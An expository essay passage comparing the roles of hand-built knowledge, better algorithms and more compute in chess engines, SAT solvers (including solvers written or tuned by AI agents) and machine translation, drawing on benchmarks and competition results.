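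The rule strongly favours shorter code. Under the standard formula, with these limits and Stockfish's 5 percent error rates, a change that has no effect on playing strength has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both tests as a new feature. If it is submitted as a simplification, the chance is about four in five. One example in the guide removes a factor that depended on the number of pawns, and it passed after 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slower ones.

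Removing the hand-written evaluation would almost certainly have failed this test, because it weakened the engine more than the rule allows. The developers removed it anyway. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, used a second, smaller network to score one-sided positions quickly, which the old evaluation had done until it was removed.

In May 2026 Stockfish's developers removed the small network too, even though its removal had failed the simplification test at both speeds they tried. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) suggest a loss of roughly three Elo points in fast games and half an Elo point in very slow ones. The developer who made the change gave upkeep as the reason, because Stockfish had two network designs to maintain, two networks to train and extra code to handle their different sizes. The small network had also misjudged a fortress, a position that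 a player can hold despite having much less material. Learned parts can therefore become a maintenance burden, just as hand-written ones can.

### Measuring hardware against software

Chess software has improved while hardware has become faster, so a rating list alone cannot show how much of the progress came from each. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best programs' ratings rose fairly steadily, but a jump in 2008 came partly from new hardware in the tests.

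One way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run a modern engine on an old computer. In 2020 hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, simulated this by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the engine had about 3,400 Elo on recent hardware and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. It matched Kasparov's level, which hippke put at 2,850, on the equivalent of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. With software from two decades later, an ordinary desktop could have played at Kasparov's level three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him.

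The date is uncertain. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke used measurements of Stockfish's speed on old machines and estimated that it would need 1997 hardware to match Kasparov, which was later than first estimated. Commercial engines on desktop computers reached that level only in about 2006, so a gap of about ten years remained. The speeds for older machines could be wrong by a factor of a few. One measurement in the follow-up fits the earlier date better. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that the experiment assumed, which corresponds to a rating of nearly 3,000 in the results below.

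| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8's Elo |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Extra compute helps less toward the top of this range. A 16-fold increase from 4,300 positions to 68,000 adds about 900 Elo, while one from 1.1 million to 17.5 million adds only about 100.

The reverse test runs an old engine on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first played Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. hippke then compared two closer engines, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. This factor is a compute-equivalent gain, the amount by which a better method cuts the compute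 needed for the same result. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster.

Giving Stockfish 3 this eightfold increase raised its rating by 189 Elo. The gap between the two versions was 379 Elo in a rating list covering many engines and 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself, which tend to exaggerate differences. hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress. That probably overstates its share, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so measure only software gains. Adding the hardware gain to each gap brings compute's share of the total to between a quarter and a third. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, and the shares might differ in longer ones.

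A match reported in *Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2014) supports the same conclusion. Silver ran that year's Komodo engine on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won 5–1. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, and Silver's employer sold Komodo, but the newer engine's software clearly made up for a very large difference in speed.

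### Why the two tests differ

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for the reverse test and offered prizes for good experiments. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. Running a new engine on an old computer measures how far software has improved at the task older programmers faced. Running an old engine on a new computer also measures how poorly the engine uses computing power its programmers never had. Some old engines, for example, can use only one of a modern processor's cores.

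Stockfish 8's results show that the same rating lead can look like a large or small gain in efficiency, depending on how powerful the computer is. Near the top of the range, an engine that is 100 Elo behind needs about 16 times as much compute to catch up. It needs only about 30 percent more between 17,000 and 34,000 positions per move, where doubling the compute adds 277 Elo.

The test on old hardware has its own bias in favour of new software. Stockfish's developers tuned its evaluation and search with huge numbers of games on modern computers, so a copy on a 486 benefits from compute that nobody had in 1994. Christiano wanted experimenters to exclude or at least measure knowledge gained this way. But hardly anyone now tries to write the best possible engine for a 486, so the test may understate what modern programmers could do with one.

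Neural networks make the comparison even harder. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that works similarly to AlphaZero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo at the speed of an old Pentium. Some older machines could not have run its larger networks, so part of what looks like an advance in software became useful only once the hardware to run it existed.

This may help explain why *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives compute more credit. The paper examines decades of progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes half or more of the improvement to computing power. But its estimate implicitly includes the changes to algorithms that programmers needed to use that power, which is Christiano's third source. Researchers have also tested old and new programs for logic problems on old and new machines.

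### Sutton's reading of chess

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton attributes Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue to "massive, deep search" and says that it dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had relied on human understanding of the game. All leading engines do use search. But the Deep Blue team had also written thousands of chess features into the machine's evaluation, and improving them was the team's main work in the year before the victory.

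Speed alone also explains little of the later progress. The Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero searched 70 million positions a second, fewer than Deep Blue had 20 years earlier, but was far stronger than any human. According to its developers, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful computers. That is only about four times Deep Blue's average, although the calculation for each position is different. Much of the added strength came from better methods for choosing which lines to search and judging the resulting positions.

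These gains do not necessarily count against Sutton, who does not object to efficient general methods. Alpha-beta pruning works in many games, and the networks that replaced hand-written evaluations learn from data. The removal of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation is close to what he would have predicted. But it came 26 years after Deep Blue's victory, and for most of that time a developer who wanted the strongest engine was right to keep tuning chess knowledge by hand. Many of the rules for choosing which lines to search deeply are still specific to chess.

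The most general approach has not produced the strongest engine either. Stockfish's developers describe Leela as the opponent in most tournament finals at the time of Stockfish 16, and Stockfish still leads in 2026, partly because it learns from Leela. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Leela's judgements come from large-scale self-play, and Stockfish's small, chess-specific network learns to approximate them with little enough computation to keep the search fast.

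Software has continued to improve quickly. Stockfish's developers say that version 17, from 2024, can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14, from 2021, at about the same quality. Versions 18 and 19 each gained up to about 45 Elo over the previous major version. Some of this progress again came from people choosing which features of a chess position to give the network. Version 18 added features for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added features for pairs of pawns and removed threat features that had turned out to be redundant. Because training now sets the features' values, developers can remove one without retuning thousands of others by hand.

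## SAT solvers: new algorithms on old machines

SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Engineers use them to check circuits and software, and package managers use them to find compatible programs. Like chess, the problem has stayed the same for decades, and researchers have compared solvers in competitions since 1992. In 2020 three researchers ran modern solvers on a real machine from 1999, whereas the chess experiments had only simulated old computers.

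### The satisfiability problem

Suppose that a program needs package A or package B, that A needs package C, and that B clashes with C. If *a*, *b* and *c* are true when the user installs the matching package, these conditions become a formula:

*(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)*

Each bracket is a clause, and at least one item in every clause has to be true. Three variables have eight possible combinations of values, and two of them satisfy this formula: A and C without B, or B alone. If the program itself also conflicted with A and needed C, no combination would work, and the formula would be unsatisfiable.

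Every extra variable doubles the number of combinations of true/false values, so a formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT (short for satisfiability) is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for every SAT formula, and one would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and design.

### Backtracking and clause learning

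In the early 1990s most solvers that could search exhaustively used backtracking. Such a solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values this forces. In the package example, setting *a* to true forces *c* to be true and then *b* to be false, which solves the formula after one choice. If the solver reaches a contradiction, it undoes its most recent choice and tries the opposite value.

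This can waste an enormous amount of work. Consider a larger formula that includes these four clauses:

*(not a or not b or c) and (not a or not b or not c) and (not a or b or d) and (not a or b or not d)*

If *a* and *b* are both true, the first clause requires *c* to be true and the second requires it to be false. If *a* is true and *b* is false, the last two clauses require *d* to be both true and false. So *a* has to be false. Suppose the solver starts by setting *a* to true, then sets 20 other variables that do not appear in these clauses, and only then tries *b*. Both values of *b* fail. The solver changes the last of the 20 variables and tries *b* again, with the same result. It reaches two dead ends for each of the 1,048,576 settings of the 20 variables, about 2.1 million in all, before it goes back and changes *a*.

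At the first dead end, a clause-learning solver traces the contradiction over *c* back to the choices of *a* and *b*, and adds a new clause, *(not a or not b)*. This clause follows from the original formula, so adding it changes no answers, but it rules out the other 1,048,575 dead ends in which *a* and *b* are both true. The solver also jumps back past the 20 irrelevant choices. With *a* still true, the new clause forces *b* to be false, which produces the contradiction over *d*. The solver traces this one to *a* alone and learns that *a* is false, having reached two dead ends instead of 2.1 million.

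Clause learning became dominant in the late 1990s, along with better ways to choose the next variable and to store clauses so that the solver rarely has to look at most of them. These techniques contain no knowledge of circuits or packages, so the same program can work on either. In this way, they are more like merge sort than XCON's rules.

### The Time Leap Challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) asked whether two decades of better algorithms had helped more than two decades of better hardware. They took the idea from a thought experiment about mixed-integer programming, which is mathematical optimisation where some quantities must be whole numbers.

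The comparison used two computers, one from 1999 with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and one from 2019 with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The problems came from earlier competitions and included industrial, random and mathematical ones. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
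|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | *94* | *191* |

On average, the new solvers finished 94 problems on the old computer, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new one. The new solvers also lead when comparing only the best or only the worst from each group. But the old solvers differed from each other in which problems they could finish. Together, the three old solvers finished 124 different problems on the new computer, as many as the three new solvers together finished on the old one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, with no clear winner.

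The two kinds of progress reinforced each other. Old solvers on old hardware finished an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27, and new solvers alone added 41. Together they finished 191, compared with the roughly 121 expected from adding the two gains or the 142 expected from multiplying the improvements. About half of the total gain therefore appeared only when both changed, so it makes little sense to credit that half to either one. The choice of problems may have enlarged this effect, because the set concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and one improvement alone could leave many of them just out of reach.

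As in chess, part of the explanation is that programmers write for the computers they have. MapleSat won the 2019 competition and came first on the new machine, but it came last of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected its data structures, its policies for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, siege solved 56 more problems on the new computer than on the old one, while Grasp solved only three more.

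Fichte and colleagues also list limits to their test. They could not completely separate the effects of hardware from those of algorithms, and other problems or solvers might have given a different result. They left out parallel solvers because the old computer had no parallel hardware. The newest competition problems were too large for it, so they chose smaller ones. The old solvers benefited from modern compilers and operating systems. The researchers did not check that the solvers' answers were correct. They did not plan to repeat the test with an open call for entries, because developers would tune their solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison.

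### Competition winners on one machine

In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison that isolated the effect of software. They ran competition winners from 1992 onwards and other historically important solvers on identical modern computers. They were answering a claim that SAT solving had made no major breakthrough in almost two decades. They name Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created the solver Grasp, as two notable proponents of that claim.

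| Solver | Solved of 300 problems from 2011 | Solved of 400 problems from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997 version) | 35 | 7 |
| zChaff (2004) | 108 | 32 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 235 | 245 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 |

The results show steady improvement after 2008, with no single jump like the one in the early 2000s. The size of the measured improvement depends on the problems used. Kissat-MAB solved 27 percent more problems than MiniSat on the 2011 set and 49 percent more on the 2022 set. Competition organisers look for problems that challenge current solvers, and older solvers were never tuned for those problems.

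Recent competitions also suggest how much extra hardware adds. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, lists the results of that year's contest. The best solver running on one processor core finished 276 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The group's own solver finished 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200. Measured in cores multiplied by seconds, the 32-core run had up to 6.4 times as much computing available per problem as the single-core run and solved 24 more problems. The 800-core run had five times as much as the 32-core run and solved one more. The comparison is rough because the single-core and multi-core results came from different solvers on different machines. The 800 cores produced answers much sooner, which may be what a user wants.

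### When compute cannot replace an algorithm

As with search in chess, faster computers barely help a method whose running time doubles with every extra variable. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs about 37 years to try every combination of 60 variables. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 80 variables in the same time.

Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written versions of several methods in a uniform style and without hardware tricks. His plain backtracking solver finished six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one, so twenty years of hardware progress did not help it. His clause-learning solver finished 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Simplifying the formulas first with a separate program also helped. With that step, backtracking on the new computer finished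 45 problems, more than clause learning did on the old one.

Some problems can be hard for clause-learning solvers, such as those in which each condition requires an odd, or an even, number of certain variables to be true. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that a clause-learning solver can need an exponentially long proof to show that such conditions contradict each other. Gauss–Jordan elimination, which adds equations together so that variables cancel, can show this in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the problem's size. For 1,000 equations in 1,000 variables, that is about a billion simple steps, which a modern computer performs in seconds. But elimination works only on conditions of this type.

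Even the best solvers take exponential time in the worst case. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, note that nobody knows a method that solves every SAT formula with *n* variables in time proportional to 1.99999ⁿ, barely better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can still handle some real formulas with millions of variables, because formulas that describe circuits and programs have regularities that random formulas lack. Clause learning is valuable because it exploits these regularities without anyone having to describe them.

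### When a better algorithm hardly matters

Alman and Vassilevska Williams' main result, from October 2026, is an example of the opposite. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and for decades researchers had improved on this only by factors that grow very slowly with *n*. Many treated *n*² as a limit and used it to argue that other problems were hard too. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered a method that takes time proportional to *n*^1.9992, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. The method converts 3SUM into multiplications of long, thin tables of numbers and skips calculations that contribute only to unneeded results.

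The new method reduces the number of steps by a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, this factor is about 1.017, which saves 1.6 percent of the time. A processor 2 percent faster would save more. To halve the time, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Even the 1.6 percent figure holds only if each step takes as long as before. The formula for running time leaves out constant overheads, and the new method is far more complicated than the old one. If the new method needed twice as much work per step, it would be slower on any list that could exist.

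The discovery matters to theorists because it disproves a long-standing hypothesis and, through known conversions between problems, yields faster algorithms for finding shortest routes and comparing tree-shaped data. A company that runs 3SUM today has no reason to replace its code, although somebody may later find a much smaller exponent.

Even merge sort's far larger saving depends on the length of the list. For ten items it needs at most 25 comparisons instead of 45, a difference nobody would notice. A team therefore needs to know how large its inputs are, as well as how the running time grows, before paying for a better algorithm.

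### Keeping solvers usable

The rules of logic, like those of chess, do not change, and solvers still read a file format proposed in 1993. Old solvers stopped working because the computers around them changed. Compilers became stricter, processors moved from 32 to 64 bits, and libraries that the solvers relied on disappeared.

Fichte and colleagues could not find the source code of siege, even after asking others in the field. Its author had retired and the code seems to be lost, so they could run only the compiled program. BerkMin, another leading solver of the period, also survived only as a compiled program. It needed an old system library, and they could not get it to run on a modern version of Linux. Some old solvers whose source code did survive crashed more often or solved fewer problems when the researchers compiled them for 64-bit machines.

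Biere and colleagues got BerkMin running. For the solvers whose source code they had, they wrote 9,758 lines of patches, including the files needed to build the programs. The oldest took the most effort. Several solvers had a fixed limit on the length of a line or clause and cut off anything longer without warning, which could change the problem. Three solvers were available only as compiled programs, without source code, and one of these dated from 2015, so age was not the only reason code was lost.

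MiniSat fared much better. Its developers began it around 2003 to give other researchers a compact, readable and efficient solver. Biere and colleagues typically made only small changes to get it to work with newer compilers. Its simplicity was also only a small disadvantage at first. In the Time Leap Challenge, the 2008 version solved 178 problems on the new computer, 17 fewer than the 2019 champion. The gap is larger on the problems from 2022, where Kissat-MAB solved 94 that MiniSat did not.

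Simpler code can still win. SAtRes describes its parallel solver as the "latest, simplified version" in *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

Retiring a SAT solver is also easier than retiring most software. Because solvers share a file format, a user can often replace one with another without changing the formulas. Users can also check a solver's answers. They can test a satisfying combination by plugging in the values, and for unsatisfiable formulas, a solver can write out a proof for a small, separately verified program to check. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists such proofs and open source code among the competition's key rules. The open source rule should also prevent another loss like siege's.

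### Solvers improved or written by AI agents

Checkable answers also make SAT solving a good test for code written by AI. The cautious approach is to let a language model rewrite only the heuristics, the rules of thumb that decide which variable to try next or when to restart. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *AutoSAT* because they thought it impractical for a language model to write a complete modern solver. Their versions beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets and Kissat, a much stronger solver, on four.

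In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents change whole solvers. They gave two Claude models five solvers from the 2024 competition and had them plan and write changes over 70 cycles. After each cycle, 800 processors tested the new version on 400 problems in about an hour. The best new solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. The winner's developers had also used language models to improve their code.

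This approach replaced much of the expert work with up to about 56,000 processor-hours of testing, but people still had to write the rules that guided the agents. In 20 early cycles without those rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. The agents also added more than 10,000 lines of code. Yu and colleagues say the additions were so entangled that they could not easily measure what each one contributed. Anyone trying to simplify the solver would not know what was safe to remove.

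Green and colleagues had agents write small specialist solvers from scratch instead. The study used 189 families of formulas, each from a single source or type of problem. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol saw 80 percent of a family's formulas, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. An average run took an hour and a half and cost $37. One agent noticed that its formulas described rooks on a chessboard, and its solver proves them unsatisfiable by showing that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. Experts once had to write this kind of subject knowledge by hand.

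For each family, the researchers compared the best specialist with the best of four recent competition winners. The specialists were about five times faster on average, including the time to check answers, and they won on 121 of the 189 families. These figures use the best of three runs per family, so the cost was closer to $110 than $37. A general solver built from more than a hundred specialists also won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, although a different solver won the main sequential contest overall. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete for separate awards and cannot win the regular prizes.

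The specialists did less well inside real systems. Green and colleagues tried them in five systems, and the specialists beat the existing tools on new inputs in only two. In one of these, the specialist handled only 8 of the 16 new cases and declined the rest. In a tool that checks C programs, the specialist took about 2.6 times as long as the existing solver, even without checking its answers. In a separate test, a specialist did about 10,000 times worse than the general solvers because one formula had its variables in a shuffled order that the agent had never seen.

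One generated solver read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks and lost a minus sign if it fell at the boundary between two blocks, a bug similar to the one in old solvers that cut off long lines. The checker rejected the resulting wrong answer. Nearly all the specialized solvers also tested whether a formula had the structure they were designed for before trying to solve it.

Green and colleagues think that this could change which techniques are worth keeping. Maintaining a trick in a general solver used to be hard to justify if it helped with only a few formulas, but an agent can now rebuild the trick for the people who need it. If their formulas change, they can pay for a new specialized solver instead of repairing the old one. They still need a general solver for the formulas that the specialized one doesn't handle, and someone to maintain the checker.

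## Machine translation: from hand-written rules to one network for many languages

Translation differs from SAT solving, where the rules of logic never change and a program can check the answer. Languages keep acquiring new words, and two good translators will word the same paragraph differently, so someone who knows both languages has to judge the result. Since the 1960s, engineers have built translation systems in three main ways, each needing more compute and less hand-built knowledge of particular languages than the one before.

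### Dictionaries and grammar rules

SYSTRAN, which Peter Toma founded in 1968, sold the best-known rule-based system. The US Air Force used it to translate Russian, and the European Commission later used it for its documents. Linguists wrote dictionaries and grammar rules for each language pair. They could reuse some of this work for another pair with the same source language, but much of it was specific to one pair.

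*Precision over Scale* (Kulik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, which translates Polish into Silesian, a regional language that about 467,000 people in Poland use at home. To translate *I przyprowadzę dzieci* ("And I'll bring the kids"), the program first identifies each word's grammatical form; the verb, for example, is first person singular and future. It then looks up the Silesian words, applies any grammar rules that fit, and adds the right endings to produce *I przikludza dzieci*. The team drew the system's 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 rules from dictionaries, theses and articles, some more than a century old.

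Most of its mistakes come from words with two meanings. The Polish word for "worries" in "Your father worries too much" can also mean "the dead", and the program chose that meaning. More rules would fix such errors, but the team has not estimated how many it would need or how long they would take to write. Kulik and colleagues also leave open how much the system would cost to maintain. It should cost less than XCON did for the same number of rules, since Polish grammar changes far more slowly than Digital's product range did.

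### Phrase-based statistical systems

From the 1990s, researchers developed systems that learned from existing human translations. In the 2000s, the leading ones were phrase-based. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) describes the usual parts in a system for English and Pnar, a language of north-eastern India.

One program estimates which words correspond in each pair of translated sentences, working in both directions. Another extracts matching phrases of up to seven words and counts them. If a phrase occurs 100 times and matches a certain translation 60 times, that translation gets a probability of 0.6. A language model, trained only on text in the target language, estimates how natural a sequence of words is, and a reordering model scores changes in word order. A tuning step then sets the weight of each score. To translate a sentence, the system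 searches for the combination of phrases with the best weighted total.

Nobody had to write a dictionary, but engineers had to maintain all these parts for each translation direction. Because the parts depended on each other, a better word-matching program changed the table of phrases, and the old weights might no longer be the best ones. The language model for translating into English learned from 805,946 sentences, while the one for Pnar had 23,429, all from a newspaper.

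### Google's change in 2016

Google Translate began in 2006 and had more than 500 million users ten years later, according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016). In autumn 2016 Google started replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network, which reads the whole sentence and then writes the translation piece by piece. Training adjusts all the network's parts together, so engineers don't have to build a phrase table or balance separate models.

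*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the neural system made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than the earlier phrase-based system on several popular language pairs. This figure comes from bilingual raters' scores on a scale from 0 to 6, not from a count of mistakes. From Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the neural system closed 60 percent of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translators. The raters saw isolated, fairly simple sentences, so the result does not show how well the system handled whole documents.

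The designers still built several of their own ideas into the network. For example, it split rare words into shorter pieces so that it could translate words that weren't in its training data. The designers also had to correct a bias toward short translations. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a five-word translation has a probability of 0.33 and a ten-word one has 0.11, so a search for the most probable translation tends to omit parts of the source. They adjusted the scores for length and added a penalty for these omissions. These corrections work for any language, so nobody has to rewrite them when vocabulary changes.

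Google's improvement required more compute. Training one network took about a week, even with the work spread across many processors. Running it also took a lot of compute. Chinese to English alone accounted for about 18 million translations a day, according to Google Research's launch announcement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. Google used its own TPU chips to produce them quickly enough, and stored the network's numbers at lower precision to speed up the arithmetic.

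According to a widely repeated figure, the change also cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 500. People usually attribute the figure to Jeff Dean, who then led Google's deep-learning research team, and it seems to come from his talks rather than a published count. It probably compares the whole phrase-based system with only the code that defines the neural network. That code can be so short because it relies on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, which is itself a very large program. Google also needed code to prepare training text and deliver translations to users. The translation team almost certainly had much less code to maintain, but a factor of 1,000 overstates the saving for the company. Other Google products shared the toolkit and the chips, however, so translation did not bear their full cost.

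The change also made earlier expertise less valuable. Eric Lehman, a Google engineer quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that deep learning "sort of wiped out" past advantages in translation. A small start-up beat Google's new system on standard tests.

### One model for many languages

One hundred languages have 100 × 99 = 9,900 translation directions, and no company built a separate system for each. The usual shortcut was to translate into English first and then into the target language, which required only two systems for each of the other 99 languages.

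| Languages | Directions | Systems needed when translating through English | Multilingual models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 1 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 1 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 398 | 1 |

The shortcut loses information that English does not express. A Polish verb usually shows who is acting, while most English verb forms do not. Kulik and colleagues blame this for many of Google Translate's mistakes in Silesian, such as translating "I'll bring the kids" with the verb form for "they".

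Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on several language pairs. They left its design unchanged and added a marker to each input sentence to specify the target language. The network could then translate between some pairs of languages without any training examples for those pairs. For instance, after training on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish texts, it could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. Adding a small amount of text for the missing pair improved the results.

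Translation improved for languages with little training text when they shared a network with others. But a single model for 12 language pairs translated slightly worse than 12 separate models. Each pair had a much smaller share of the network's capacity than it had in a separate model, so a larger network might have narrowed the gap. Google could accept a small loss in quality to have only one model to train and run, but a company that needed only one of the pairs would have had less reason to accept it.

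### General language models and specialised systems

Language models such as Gemini and GPT take this further, because translation is only one of many things they learn. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, compares them with specialised systems. The organisers' report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), gives results for 60 systems, with professional annotators judging about half of the 30 language pairs. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, winning in 14 pairs. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex's translator scored below the large language models on every task, according to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), an interpretation by one of the organisers.

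Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised system, ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. It still led the category for smaller models with freely available weights.

In 2026 the contest covered 23 translation directions. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the human scores for 16 of them. They compared their own entry with six of the strongest systems, including two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter model specialised for translation (*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, 2026). Averaging the differences that Kanojia and colleagues report puts Lumen about level with Gemini and two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on a 100-point scale. Specialisation can therefore still produce a top system, although Lumen started as a general language model.

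Other specialised models did much worse. Kanojia and colleagues assembled their entry from the outputs of seven models, using an automatic score to choose among them. The entry was within about two points of the six strong systems where it used a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind where it used one from a smaller open model. Most of these smaller models were specialised for translation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the translations chosen from their outputs may be ones that the automatic score overrated. Two of the smaller models also ran in their standard format instead of with the contest's full instructions.

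The University of Amsterdam's entry in the 2026 WMT translation contest used extra compute while translating. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote several translations of each passage, then compared them two at a time and voted for the best. Eight translations, for example, require 28 comparisons. In tests on the previous year's data, this method clearly beat scoring each translation separately. The entry finished close to GPT-5.5 in the contest.

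### Where rules and glossaries still help

The Polish–Silesian system shows that hand-written rules can still work better than other methods when there is little text to learn from. Kulik and colleagues compared it with other systems on three tests using chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's letter sequences match those of a reference translation. They also trained TranslateGemma, a 4-billion-parameter translation model from Google, on Silesian text.

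| System | Stories (SiLTT) | Community translations (BOUQuET) | Formal text (FLORES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 34.5 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| Google Translate | 29.3 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.7 | 48.6 | 44.2 |
| TranslateGemma, no extra training | 23.6 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| TranslateGemma, 22,783 curated sentence pairs | 31.9 | 52.8 | 45.8 |
| TranslateGemma, the same plus 78,107 noisier pairs | 28.9 | 33.4 | 41.4 |

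The rule-based system won on two tests and came a close second on the third, which has been public for so long that Google's system may have been trained on it. The team made the SiLTT test itself, but the rule-based system had its largest lead on BOUQuET, which others created. Silesian got a standard spelling only in 2009, so a score that counts matching letters may also penalise a model for writing understandable Silesian with a different spelling.

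Silesian is unusually well suited to rule-based translation because it is so similar to Polish that the program can often translate word by word. English and Japanese differ far more in grammar and word order. The team also used the rules to help train the neural model, by translating the curated Silesian sentences into Polish and having a professional translator correct the results.

For languages with plenty of text, people now supply knowledge mainly through glossaries. A bank may insist on one German word for "statement" throughout its website. Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best systems in 2025 had trouble with specialised terms. WMT's (2026) rules for the following year added instructions to the texts, some with glossaries, and counted failure to follow them as a translation error. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings of a separate terminology contest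 under the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

A glossary is hand-built knowledge that someone must keep up to date, but it is easier to maintain than a rule-based translator. Like the product facts in AT&T's PROSE, it is separate from the program that uses it. The bank can change a term without retraining the model, and can use the same list with a different model later.

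### The remaining upkeep

Developers of neural systems spend much of their effort on training text. Adding the 78,107 noisier sentence pairs to TranslateGemma's training reduced its BOUQuET score from 52.8 to 33.4, almost back to its starting score. Much of the Silesian text on the web has inconsistent spelling or is heavily influenced by Polish, and Kulik and colleagues had no reliable program for filtering it. If the translator spent two minutes correcting each of the 22,783 curated pairs by hand, the work took about 760 hours.

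Automatic scores can also miss obvious failures. Kanojia and colleagues found that their first selection method chose translations in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The scoring programs gave high scores to fluent text regardless of its language. Adding a simple language detector fixed this. TranslateGemma still ranked first of the seven models on the automatic score they relied on most, but human judges gave its selected translations 54 points and Gemini's 81.

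Careful human evaluation is slow. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly qualified annotators took a median of 6.31 minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators, and found about seven times as many errors. The two groups followed different procedures, but better-qualified annotators using nearly the same procedure as WMT's still found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators.

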